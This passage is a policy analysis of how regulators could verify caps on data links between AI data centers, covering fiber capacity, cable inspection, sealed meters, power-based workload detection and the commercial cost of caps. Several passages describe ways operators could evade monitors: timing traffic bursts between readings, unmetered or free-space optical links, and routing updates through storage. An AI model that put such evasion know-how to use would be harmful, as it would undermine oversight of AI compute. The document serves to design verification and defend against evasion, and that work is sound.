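Data leaves a site's network equipment as electrical signals. A *transceiver* turns the signals into light of a single wavelength, and a *multiplexer* combines dozens of wavelengths on one glass fiber. A second fiber carries traffic in the other direction, so engineers count fibers in pairs. The cable containing the fibers leaves the building through a duct. Equipment at the far end separates the wavelengths and turns them back into electrical signals.

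Light fades with distance, so long routes need amplifier huts. Gage, who works for the network equipment maker Ciena, reports that customers joining nearby sites wanted to avoid these huts "at all costs", because each one needs land and power. Links between regions can't avoid them. If a route needs amplifiers about every 150 km, each 500 km link in the example would have at least three huts. Many routes also pass through carrier exchanges, where network operators connect their fibers to one another, so two sites can exchange data without a direct cable between them.

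At the duct, an inspector could count the fibers entering the building but not tell how much data they carry. Adding up the transceivers' rated speeds would give the capacity of the attached equipment. In an amplifier hut, the inspector could tell how many fibers are in use but not how many wavelengths each carries, because an amplifier boosts all the wavelengths in a fiber together. The hut's size is also becoming a poor guide to how many fibers it serves. Gage says traditional amplifier systems handled one fiber pair per chassis, while Ciena's new design fits about ten times as many fibers into the same racks.

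At an exchange, the carrier knows the speed of each connection it sells. If it leases dark fiber instead, the customer attaches its own equipment, and the carrier may not know how much data the fiber carries.

A single wavelength commonly carries 400 gigabits a second, according to a Microsoft talk covered by Converge Digest, and Ciena already sells 800-gigabit transceivers for links between AI sites. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen and Ciena Transmit 1.2 Tbps Wavelength Service Across 3,050 Kilometers* (2025) describes a trial at 1.2 terabits a second on a working network. AT&T reached 1.6 terabits a second over 296 km of its existing fiber, four times its previous top speed, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AT&T sets 1.6 Tbps long distance speed record* (2025). Electronic Design's *1.6T Optical Transceiver Links Long-Distance Data Centers* (2026) reports that Marvell now has a 1.6-terabit transceiver for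 linking distant data centers.

The capacity of a fiber pair is the capacity of one wavelength multiplied by the number of wavelengths. Sixty-four wavelengths of 800 gigabits a second make 51.2 terabits a second, the figure Meta gives for one pair. A Chinese trial sent about as much over 128 miles (206 km) of hollow-core fiber, in which light travels mostly through air, without regenerating the signal on the way (Uko, 2026, *China's hollow-core fiber trial pushes 51.3 Tb/s over 128 miles*). Huawei estimated five years ago that a wider range of wavelengths could take one fiber past 100 terabits a second, according to Converge Digest (2021). The laboratory record is 430 terabits a second, which NICT (2025), a Japanese government research institute, sent through fiber that meets existing standards.

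### Installed, equipped and used capacity

An agreement could limit the fiber in the ground, the equipment attached to it or the data that companies send. These can differ widely, as WhiteFiber's link shows. Its 12 strands carried nothing until the company attached equipment, so a count of installed fiber would have overstated their use. It would also understate what they could carry after an upgrade. Meta's equipment would more than double their present capacity of 136 terabits a second, and at NICT's record rate they would carry almost 2,600. IEEE ComSoc's *Optical Transport Market +24% in Q3 2026 due to Hyperscaler Cloud Demand* predicts that engineers will spend the next 18 to 24 months getting more capacity out of existing fiber.

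A limit on installed fiber would also be far too coarse to enforce a low bandwidth cap. With Meta's equipment, one fiber pair carries about 2,000 times the draft treaty's threshold of 25 gigabits a second, so a site that had to stay under that threshold regardless of the equipment it attached could have no fiber at all.

Equipment is more practical to limit. For example, a law could allow each site a single 25-gigabit port, and an inspector could check it. But a technician can swap a slow transceiver for a fast one, and how much warning inspectors get depends on how quickly the rest of the link can be ready. Equipped capacity also overstates use, because companies install spare capacity in case a cable breaks.

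Training depends on the data actually sent between sites. Measuring it requires continuous metering, and the regulator would learn of a violation only after it had started. The law would also have to specify the measurement period, because low-communication training sends data in bursts, and a limit on the peak rate would restrict it differently from a limit on the daily total. With 100-fold compression, each site in the example would send about 36 gigabytes every 91 seconds, or 35 terabytes a day. A cap of 780 megabits a second allows about 8.4 terabytes a day, so the regulator could still detect the run from daily totals alone.

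### Evidence from records, sales and images

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery, from cooperative verification, in which the inspected country helps show that it is complying. Governments can learn a good deal about installed fiber unilaterally, but they usually need cooperation to find out how much data it carries.

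| Method | Capacity it can reveal | Intrusiveness | Available today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and network diagrams | Installed, equipped and used | Medium | Companies have the diagrams, but no government appears to require them for this purpose |
| Permits and route records | Installed | Low | Yes, though incomplete |
| Carrier leases | Installed, sometimes equipped | Medium | Yes, though many are private |
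| Equipment sales | Equipped | Medium | Partly, from company and market reports |
| Satellite images | Installed, mainly during construction | Low | Yes |
| Inspection of cable entry points | Installed and equipped | High | Practical now, but needs legal access |
| Sealed meters or taps | Used | High | Components and small prototypes only |
| Whistleblowers | Installed, equipped and used | Low to medium | Practical now |

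The regulator would naturally start by having each developer declare every cable entering a site, the equipment on it, its speed and where it leads. A developer could leave out a cable, but the regulator could check the declaration against accounts from the other end of the link and, often, from a carrier in between. The declarations would reveal commercial secrets and show an attacker where to cut a cable, so the regulator would have to protect them.

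Public records are one way to check the declarations. Network builders in the United States need permits and easements (rights to use someone else's land), as Pew Charitable Trusts (2022) explains. For *InterTubes* (2015), Durairajan, Barford and colleagues used such records to map the country's long-distance fiber. They started with network operators' published maps, then checked and extended them with permits, environmental impact statements, press releases and lease agreements. One lease showed that the cable company Cox was using another operator's fiber between two cities in Florida.

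The finished map had 273 cities and 542 conduits (the pipes or trenches that hold the cables). Operators ran 2,411 links through these conduits, an average of more than four per conduit, so knowing where a conduit runs doesn't establish whose data is in it. Durairajan and colleagues acknowledge that the map is incomplete, and it leaves out most fiber within metropolitan areas. They define a long-distance link as one that spans at least 30 miles (48 km), with exceptions for shared routes and large cities. Some of Google's campuses near Omaha are half that distance apart.

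Leases show who has the right to use a fiber, and they would have revealed WhiteFiber's link, for example. But they rarely show how much capacity the customer will add. A developer that owns its fiber has no lease, and one that buys an ordinary data service from a carrier may not lease any particular fiber.

Equipment sales help mainly in finding the largest links. At 800 gigabits per wavelength, the smallest of Meta's published links between regions, at 16 petabits a second, would need 20,000 wavelengths, each with a transceiver at both ends. Orders of that size are hard to hide. IEEE ComSoc's *AOI's Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* reports a four-year agreement, with $2.2 billion of committed sales, to supply a large cloud company with 800-gigabit transceivers and lasers.

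But the ten sites in the example need only about 400 transceivers to synchronize a dense model at every step, compared with 40,000 for Meta's link. A company that buys tens of thousands could divert 400 without noticeably changing its orders. Many 800-gigabit transceivers connect equipment inside one building. A regulator would therefore need to track coherent transceivers, the type that long links use, and know where the buyer installed them.

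Satellite images can show trenches and new amplifier huts while crews are building a route. Once crews fill in the trench, little remains visible because a buried cable, unlike a data center, has no cooling equipment. Images also can't show whether a fiber is lit, and a developer that uses existing fiber may not need to dig.

### Inspecting and metering the edge of a site

Inspectors could get much better evidence where cables enter a declared site. They could count the fibers, read the transceivers' rated speeds, trace each cable to its equipment and seal unused ducts. They would need access to network rooms, but not to the servers or the models running on them.

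The main weakness is that a site could have an entry point the inspectors don't know about. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by checking a facility's design for hidden rooms or piping, including during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers to find hidden chips, and inspectors could look for undeclared ducts on the same visits. This is harder at a finished campus, where many cables are already underground. Cameras could watch the known entry points between visits, and most data centers already have security cameras.

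A tap would measure the traffic itself. The simplest kind is a glass splitter that diverts part of the light in a fiber to a monitoring device. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that financial firms and regulators already rely on monitoring devices that handle 10 to 400 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange has installed dozens of them.

Baker and colleagues mostly consider taps between chips, where the equipment is proprietary and extremely fast. They warn that a tap can't store all the traffic it monitors. Even at the edge of a site, recording 32 terabits a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every quarter of a second. But a link cap only requires the tap to count bits, which takes almost no storage and works on encrypted data too.

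Cankaya estimates that inspecting 60 terabits a second at a site's edge would take about 150 programmable chips and 300 transceivers and cost $885,000 in total, or about 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. At the same rate, inspecting a 16-petabit link would take about 40,000 chips and cost about $240 million. A low link cap would make metering cheaper, because each site's legal traffic would fit through a few devices.

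The operator and the inspector also both have to trust the device that measures the traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for every data cable leaving a site that wouldn't require either side to trust a processor supplied by the other. The gateway would give the inspector *hashes*, short fingerprints of the traffic, to check later whether the operator's records were genuine. An optical splitter would let the operator see everything the gateway sent to the inspector and confirm that no secrets were leaking.

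A simple cap on volume wouldn't need the hashes but could use the same arrangement of splitters. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes engineering work on part of the problem, and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes taps that governments could add to existing data centers.

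In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a bandwidth monitor on four GPUs in two machines. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. They then tried to evade the monitor with DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps. This cut the total data sent from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second, far above the alarm threshold of 1 megabyte a second.

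The test supports the basic idea of a meter, but its conditions were easy. The gap in traffic between training and inference is much smaller for a whole campus than for two machines. The monitor was also software running on the developer's own computers, a setup Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable". It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a developer could have timed bursts of traffic to fall between readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin countered this with a second alarm for any hour in which total traffic passed 2 gigabytes. Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototypes of physical taps, but nobody appears to have tested a sealed meter on all the cables leaving a large AI site.

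Harack and colleagues think governments can't yet verify rules about what a data center computes, but could after a few years of serious work. Inspectors might be able to verify a cap on data volume sooner, because they wouldn't need to know what the chips are computing.

An unmetered connection is a greater danger than data hidden in metered traffic. Cankaya roughly estimates that an operator could hide about 100 bits a second in traffic that passes through a well-designed tap, so a single 20-gigabyte update would take about 50 years to send. An unmetered cable could carry it in seconds. The connection could also be wireless. Taara sells equipment that sends data through the air on a beam of light, and has demonstrated it over 14 km. IEEE ComSoc's *Taara Demonstrates 14-km Free-Space Optical Link with AT&T and Nokia* reports that two Taara links at a stadium took hours to install and delivered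 up to 20 gigabits a second. A similar link could join a capped site to a carrier exchange a few kilometers away, so inspectors would have to check the roof for optical equipment as well as the ducts for cables.

### What employees could report

Whistleblowers could reveal an undeclared cable, a faster transceiver or a bypassed meter. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple enough to start now, but say the results would depend on how many people took part in a violation and how loyal they were. They suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told the regulator, and meet inspectors regularly in person. A network engineer who saw the declared diagram would know if a cable was missing from it.

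A large link has many potential witnesses, including construction crews, carrier staff and the technicians who install thousands of transceivers. A single technician might be able to install a small one. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people who develop models, although data centers would still need people to build and maintain them.

### A few large links or many small ones

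The data rates calculated earlier for the ten sites show how quickly the physical evidence disappears as training methods improve.

| Training method | Data rate out of each site | 800-gigabit wavelengths needed |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, mixture-of-experts model | 570 terabits a second | About 710 |
| Synchronous, dense model | 32 terabits a second | 40 |
| Low-communication, 16-bit updates | 320 gigabits a second | 40% of one |
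| Low-communication, 4-bit updates | 80 gigabits a second | 10% of one |
| Low-communication, 100-fold compression | 3.2 gigabits a second | 0.4% of one |
| Reinforcement learning, changed weights only | 67 megabits a second | Less than 0.01% of one |

Records, sales and images have a reasonable chance of revealing the first kind of link. They might reveal the second if the developer had to build a new route. The other four fit within one wavelength, which a site could have for many reasons, and the developer could buy that capacity from a carrier as an ordinary service. A map of fiber routes or a list of transceiver orders would not distinguish such a site from one that complied with the cap.

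For these methods, the regulator has to meter the edge of each site. Ten sites form 45 pairs, and data can travel between any two sites through carriers or cloud storage, but the regulator only needs to secure ten boundaries because all of the data has to leave one of the sites. Lowering the site cap to 10,000 H100-equivalents would raise the number of boundaries to a hundred for the same total capacity. Harack and colleagues make the cautious assumption that developers will be able to train across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

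Even a regulator that could measure a site's traffic perfectly would still have to work out what the traffic was for. Cankaya calculates that 256 H100s serving customers would send about 0.77 gigabits a second, because software typically wraps each token in about 250 bytes of formatting. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would send about 300 gigabits a second, nearly four times as much as it would need for training with 4-bit updates.

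## Telling training traffic from inference, storage and replication

Because customer traffic can exceed training traffic, a cap on speed alone could permit joint training or disrupt ordinary business. An agreement could instead allow links of any speed but forbid companies from using them for joint training. The regulator would then have to determine what the traffic was for, usually without reading it.

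### The pattern of each kind of traffic

The training and user-request rates below are for the ten-site example. Storage traffic varies too much between companies for a typical figure.

| Traffic | Volume at each site | Direction | Regularity and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, every step | 32 terabits a second | Equal in and out, always among the same sites | An exchange every 0.9 seconds, day and night |
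| Low-communication updates | 3.2 to 320 gigabits a second on average | In and out, among the same sites | Every 91 seconds, or in smaller pieces in between |
| New weights for rollouts | 67 megabits to 13 gigabits a second | From the training site to the others, with text coming back | Every few minutes to every few tens of minutes |
| User requests | Up to about 300 gigabits a second | Mostly out, to many addresses | Rises and falls with demand |
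| Database replication | Depends on how often records change | Usually from a main copy to the others | Continuous small messages |
| Backups | Large | One way, to a few storage sites | Often on a schedule |
| Movement of datasets | Very large for a short time | One way, between a few machines | Irregular bursts |

Synchronous training is easy to tell from other traffic because few other activities send tens of terabits a second among the same sites continuously for a month. The run also slows down as soon as the exchange does.

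Rare, compressed training updates look much more like storage traffic. The storage company Backblaze reports in *Network Stats for Q3 2025* that AI datasets move in bursts between a small number of addresses, while traditional workloads move steadily. Rare, compressed training updates also travel in bursts between a few machines.

Sending out new weights also resembles ordinary copying between data centers. *Effingo* (Nawrot and Morton, 2023) describes the service Google uses for such copying. Google copies data to guard against loss, keep it close to users and use spare storage. To save capacity on undersea cables, the service may send one copy to another continent and make further copies from there. It would make sense for a developer to send new weights to several rollout sites the same way.

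Backups and joint training can send identical data between sites. If a company copies a half-trained model to a second site, the copy is a backup if it stays on a disk, but part of a joint training run if the second site averages it with its own version. Measurements of the link alone can't distinguish the two, because they don't show how the receiving site uses the data.

### What remains visible under encryption

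Encryption hides the content of a message, but network equipment still has to read the destination to deliver it. An observer with access to that equipment can therefore usually record the source, destination, starting time, duration and size of each *flow* of data. If a company encrypts everything on a link together, an observer outside the site may see only the total data rate.

*FLARE* (2025) shows that an observer can infer a model's architecture from network metadata alone, the kind of information that flow records contain. However, it shows this in a wireless setting and for federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

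*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test on large clusters. The system first groups GPUs that exchange data, since GPUs in different training jobs don't normally communicate. It then uses timing and size to distinguish pipeline transfers, which occur throughout a step and have consistent sizes, from gradient exchanges, which come at the end of a step and consist of flows of varying sizes. From one minute of records, it identified all 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and how each job split its work, with 100% accuracy.

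These were favorable conditions. The system had access to addresses inside the cluster and to information about which GPUs shared a machine. It was also distinguishing training jobs from one another on a platform built for training, so the test doesn't show how well it would distinguish training from backups. Nobody was trying to mislead it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did test a network monitor against deliberate evasion, but with only four GPUs. No one appears to have published an accuracy figure for encrypted links that carry many kinds of traffic between large campuses.

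### Evidence from the chips' behavior

Most tests against an operator with a reason to mislead have measured chips rather than network links. A chip draws power differently in training than in inference because training includes a backward pass and parameter updates.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites an early test in which no one was trying to evade detection. Classifiers using records from an MIT computing system distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) added 20 families of evasion strategies. It used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second on nine types of GPU.

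An operator that controls the software could falsify those readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They tested 17 AI models, 25 other workloads and four evasion strategies. The evasion strategies reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but needed no examples of forbidden work, because he recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that didn't match. Run continuously, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson also found that a faulty recording of the permitted work could make the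 monitor miss training without any warning. Running known training as a check would expose only some of these failures.

A meter for a whole facility would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a synchronous run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange data together, so the facility's power rises and falls with each step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that tracks this rhythm and found that two readings a second were enough. They searched for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The example's steps fall in that range, but the 20-second steps in Meta's test with 98,000 H100s do not. Other regular loads, including some non-AI programs and large batches of inference, can also cause false positives.

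| Study | Test conditions | Result without deception | Result against an operator trying to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, LLMPrism | Network flows inside one cluster, 2,880 GPUs | 100% | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings, up to 8 GPUs at a time | 98.2% | 92% on average for unfamiliar strategies, 43–87% in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | External probe, one GPU | 97% | At least 99% for three unfamiliar strategies; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
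| Kimpson | External probe, one GPU | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | At least 99.9% for five fixed strategies; no test of an operator that adapts to the detector |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96%, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |

The strategy in the last row escaped detection most often, but in a small test it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, so hiding a run this way would take much more computation.

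These results are encouraging for a ban on training, but a site cap legally allows each of the ten sites to train its own model. In low-communication training, a site spends the 91 seconds between exchanges doing the same work as a site that trains alone. A power meter could show that a site declared for inference was training, but not that two training sites were working on the same model. A site generating rollouts would pass as an inference site, because generating rollouts is inference.

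Synchronous training might be detectable because power use at all ten sites would rise and fall together. A regulator could compare the sites' meters, though none of these studies tried this. Ansari also cautions that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as the two converge. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying workloads from measurements such as power use would be difficult against a state, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

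### A 3-gigabit flow between two cloud regions

With 100-fold compression and 100 local steps, each site in the example sends an average of 3.2 gigabits a second. Google's copying service gives an idea of how that compares with ordinary replication. It moves more than an exabyte (a million terabytes) on a typical day across dozens of clusters, according to GIXtools' *Google’s scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024*. Suppose there are 40 clusters, which makes 1,560 routes if each direction counts separately:

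1 exabyte a day ≈ 93 terabits a second

93 terabits a second ÷ 1,560 routes ≈ 59 gigabits a second per route

If a site sent all its updates to one neighbor, they would add about 5% to the traffic on an average route. This estimate depends on a guess at the number of clusters. The increase would be about 1% with 20 clusters and about 22% with 80. Routes between two large regions probably carry more traffic than average, which would make the increase smaller. Effingo is also only one service at one company.

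By contrast, synchronous training would send 16 terabits a second to each neighbor, about 270 times the traffic on the average route, and anyone watching the total would notice. A 5% increase would be much harder to notice because, according to Nawrot and Morton, traffic patterns sometimes change rapidly.

The regularity of the updates is a better clue than their volume. A site would send 36 gigabytes every 91 seconds for about a month, and an observer with detailed flow records might spot that. But scheduled backups are regular too, and a developer that sends updates in fragments to reduce waiting produces less distinct bursts. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the 1,560 routes each day would also give the regulator about 16 false alarms a day to investigate at this one company.

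### Checking declared use

A regulator could avoid much of this guesswork by requiring companies to declare what they use their links for, then checking the declarations or restricting what each link can do.

| Approach | Confidentiality cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared workloads, with samples recomputed | High, because samples can contain model parameters and customers' prompts | Designs and limited experiments |
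| Logs from the chips | Low in principle, because a log can leave out the underlying data | Early design, with unsolved security problems |
| Separate networks for separate uses | Low to medium, because inspectors see the network's layout | Possible with existing equipment, but disruptive |
| Limits on total volume | Low, because a meter only counts data | Closest to use, though large sites still need tested, sealed meters |

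To make recomputation possible, a company would keep the data needed to repeat its work. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest choosing random pairs of consecutive saved versions of a model and repeating the training between them. For inference, the regulator could rerun randomly chosen prompts. Even if the results match, the regulator must still rule out records constructed to produce the match. Baker and colleagues list possible safeguards, such as requiring verifiably random starting parameters, but researchers have tested few of them.

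The traffic itself can be sampled too. With the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, the regulator could choose hashes at random and have the company produce the data behind them. The number of samples needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the total traffic:

chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^number of samples

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 samples would give a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affects 0.1% of records. If training updates made up 5% of the records on a route, 60 samples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one update. Random sampling could therefore find a flow that would be hard to notice in the route's total traffic.

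The regulator would still have to tell whether the sampled record was an update or a backup, which might mean rerunning the job that produced it. Using intercepted data to verify that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. The company would also have to store about 3.2 petabytes a day for a site sending 300 gigabits a second, though Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to be a negligible part of a data center's cost.

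Cloud companies could start with something simpler. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that they collect customers' declarations and classify workloads partly from billing data they already have. This would reveal less, but it wouldn't cover companies that run their own chips.

Chips could themselves log whether a training job used an update from another site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that issue "receipts" describing what data a chip processed and how. The processors would combine detailed receipts into a summary, so the regulator would learn the conclusion without seeing the model or the data. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari described the broader framework as still at an early design stage. O'Gara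 and colleagues stress that such hardware must withstand physical tampering, possibly by states, and must not leak trade secrets.

Separate networks would reduce the need to interpret traffic. For example, a law could allow a fast link between two sites' storage systems but only a slow one between their accelerators. Separating networks by use has some precedent. Google built a network called B4 to connect its data centers to one another, alongside its other backbone, B2. But *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google is now merging the two, partly because of the demands of cloud and AI workloads. A separation rule would push companies in the opposite direction. The rule would also fail if accelerators could read updates from the storage system, as Cursor's rollout clusters did.

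A limit on total volume needs the least information, although even traffic totals have some commercial value. *Measurement-based Resource Allocation and Control in Data Centers* (2024) notes that companies treat their traffic patterns as sensitive because these could reveal details of their infrastructure to competitors. The bigger problem is that a limit low enough to stop compressed training updates would also stop most replication. The updates would use about 35 terabytes a day at each site in the example, while the average route in the Google estimate carries about 640 terabytes a day.

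An agreement could get around this by limiting only undocumented traffic. A company could move any amount of data whose purpose it could prove, plus perhaps one terabyte a day from each site without explanation. Compressed training updates would far exceed that allowance, but reinforcement learning might not, because sending only the changed weights to one rollout site takes about 0.7 terabytes a day.

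## Commercial traffic that a link cap would restrict

A link cap would also affect companies that never train a model across sites. How much it would affect them depends on what their links carry now, and on whether a law could exempt that traffic without also exempting training updates.

### What the links carry

Much of the traffic between data centers consists of copies. *Lessons Learned from B4, Google's SDN WAN* (Mandal, 2015) explains that Google built its first backbone between data centers to replicate content and serve it close to users. Companies also keep copies in case a site fails, and regulated businesses such as banks may be legally required to. Google's copying service, Effingo, has more than 10,000 users, according to GIXtools, and moves about 93 terabits a second in total. If that traffic is spread over 40 clusters, the guess used earlier, the average cluster sends about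 2.3 terabits a second.

Companies can schedule backups for quiet hours, but a company restoring a failed service wants its data immediately. Copying very large amounts of data can take a long time even on a fast connection. EEJournal (2017) reported that Amazon rented out a truck that held 100 petabytes and took ten days to fill at one terabit a second. Companies also need spare capacity in case other networks fail. Google's *How we built Cloud WAN to support businesses* describes an outage in Africa during which affected businesses bought capacity on Google's undersea cable.

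Customers move their own data and computing work too. Google Cloud sells connections of up to 3.2 terabits a second, which would be enough for two of the example's capped sites to train synchronously and finish within six months. Mauldin's *Connecting the AI Revolution* (2026) notes that Google also shifts work to whichever of its data centers have power and chips available.

Inference needs little bandwidth between sites if only the user's question and the answer travel between them. It needs far more if one site processes the prompt and another generates the answer, because the first site must then send the *KV cache*, the working memory that the model builds up as it processes the prompt. Companies might split the work this way because some chips are better at processing prompts and others at generating answers, and the two kinds are often in different places.

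*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a study from Moonshot and Tsinghua University, uses measurements of a trillion-parameter model to estimate that a group of 32 Nvidia H200s reading long prompts would send about 13 gigabits a second. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H200s, which compute as fast as H100s, would send about 41 terabits a second if it did only this work. That is more than the 32 terabits a second that synchronous training needs. With longer prompts and a different model, the study's figures imply about 18 terabits a second. Both models are designed to keep the cache small, and one model without that design would need more than 700 terabits a second.

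The study estimates that splitting inference this way serves about 15% more requests for the same money, a smaller benefit than one would expect from the amount of traffic. A company that couldn't split inference would lose that gain but could still serve its customers from one site.

### The size and growth of the market

The backbones of the largest cloud companies carry petabits a second. Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability* puts the network's overall capacity at 18 petabits a second, three times the figure in mid-2024. It also gives more than 4 petabits for the wide area network, but doesn't explain how the two figures relate. The links between one pair of Meta's AI regions would carry 48 petabits at the top of the company's published range, more than twice Microsoft's larger figure. Google's entire copying service would fill less than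 1% of the smallest link in Meta's range.

But ordinary traffic is growing quickly. Google Cloud reports that traffic on its wide area network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025, or about 58% a year.

Zayo, which leases fiber to WhiteFiber, reports in *Organizations That Treat Networks as an AI Afterthought Will Struggle* that demand for long-haul dark fiber doubled between 2024 and 2025. It had reported growth of 53% the year before. These figures describe Zayo's own customers, and the company has an interest in persuading others to buy early.

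Independent figures also show fast growth, though they measure equipment rather than fiber. *Optical Transport Market Grew to $16 Billion in 2025* (2026), by the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, says the optical transport market grew 10% that year. Sales of equipment for connecting data centers grew nearly 40%, and cloud companies' direct purchases grew about 50%. IEEE ComSoc reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the market was 24% larger than a year earlier and North American cloud companies' purchases were up 75%. Dell'Oro's Jimmy Yu thinks cloud purchases would have more than doubled if suppliers could have met demand. Some suppliers are quoting delivery dates in 2028.

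In July 2026, Google agreed to a dark fiber deal with Verizon worth more than $1 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*. The deal also makes Zayo's doubling plausible for the largest buyers, but the market as a whole is growing more slowly. Cloud companies accounted for only 34% of equipment revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lightwave's *Data center interconnect (DCI) IPoDWDM and WDM system use grew 45%*.

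None of these figures measures how much of the demand comes from training. Zayo attributes its long-haul growth to connections between AI data centers, and it attributes the growth in fiber within cities partly to inference. Mauldin, of the research firm TeleGeography, says it isn't possible to isolate AI's share of international bandwidth. Companies that run large content, cloud and AI networks used 75% of that bandwidth in 2025, but he cautions that video, social media and ordinary cloud services still account for a great deal of demand.

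### Three possible caps

The table shows the effect of three caps on all data entering or leaving a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The replication row uses the average Google cluster, and the video row assumes 5 megabits a second per viewer. The training rows are for the ten-site example and include only time lost to communication.

| Use | 30 terabits a second | 300 gigabits a second | 3 gigabits a second |
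|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a 2-terabyte model | Half a second | 53 seconds | 89 minutes |
| Text for users, with ordinary formatting | Fits | Just fits | About 1% fits |
| AI-generated video | 6 million viewers at once | 60,000 | 600 |
| Replication | Fits | About 13% fits | About 0.1% fits |
| Restoring 100 petabytes | 7 hours | 31 days | 8.5 years |
| Reading prompts for another site | At least 70% of the chips | Under 2% of the chips | Fewer than 20 chips |
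| Synchronous training, dense model | About 90% of full speed | About 1% | Stopped |
| Low-communication training, 4-bit updates | Full speed | Full speed | About 4% |
| Low-communication training, 100-fold compression | Full speed | Full speed | About 94%, or 14% if incoming updates are larger |
| Reinforcement learning, changed weights only | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed |

A cap of 30 terabits would do little harm to business, but it would also do little to prevent joint training. It would stop a mixture-of-experts model from synchronizing its gradients at every step, but the developer could run a pipeline between sites instead. The cap would have to be below about 2.8 terabits to keep even two sites from finishing the example's run synchronously within six months. The average Google cluster already sends nearly that much traffic to replicate data. If replication kept growing 58%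 a year, it would pass 2.8 terabits within six months.

A cap of 300 gigabits would reliably stop synchronous training. A site that served only text could operate under the cap if it sent almost nothing else, but one that also stored large amounts of customers' data could not, because replication would slow to a fraction of its present rate and recovery from a failure could take weeks. Low-communication training would continue at full speed, so the cap would impose a substantial commercial cost while only making developers change their training method.

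A 3-gigabit cap would make 4-bit updates every 100 steps impractical. Heavily compressed updates would still get through, although a cap on incoming data would slow the method used for Covenant-72B. Synchronizing every 300 steps would restore that method to about 40% of full speed, enough to finish the run within six months unless much more learning was lost than the tests suggest. Reinforcement learning would not slow.

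Companies could still serve text under a cap of 3 gigabits a second if they removed most of the formatting, since the bare tokens need only about 530 megabits a second. Moving a user's conversation to another site would be harder. In the measurements from *Prefill-as-a-Service*, the cache for a 128,000-token prompt is about 2.4 gigabytes. Sending it would use the site's whole allowance for 6.5 seconds, almost as long as the 7.4 seconds eight H200s would take to process the prompt again.

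Companies need somewhat less traffic between sites than they send today. Converge Digest reports that Meta is already reducing the data its services fetch from other regions and storing more of it locally. A cap would give other companies a reason to do the same, but local caching can't replace a backup in another city.

### Capping only the accelerator halls

A law could restrict less commercial traffic by capping only the links that end in buildings full of accelerators. Storage and ordinary servers on the same campus could then exchange data with outside networks without a cap.

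Some companies could adapt to a link cap more easily than others. Meta has one backbone for traffic toward users, another for general traffic between data centers and a third for AI clusters, so it could slow the third and leave the others alone. Microsoft's dedicated AI network carries work for its Copilot products as well as for OpenAI and its own research team, according to TechInformed, so a cap there would slow a commercial service. Google might have to undo part of the backbone merger that Alimi and colleagues describe.

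Inspectors couldn't tell from the equipment alone which links to cap. Dell'Oro Group (2026) forecast in June that links between AI sites would drive sales of a type of optical module that cloud companies also use to connect ordinary data centers.

This exemption would make the cap possible to evade. The accelerators could write an update to a nearby storage system, which could then send it to another site at full speed. The regulator would therefore also have to cap the connection between the accelerator hall and the rest of the campus.

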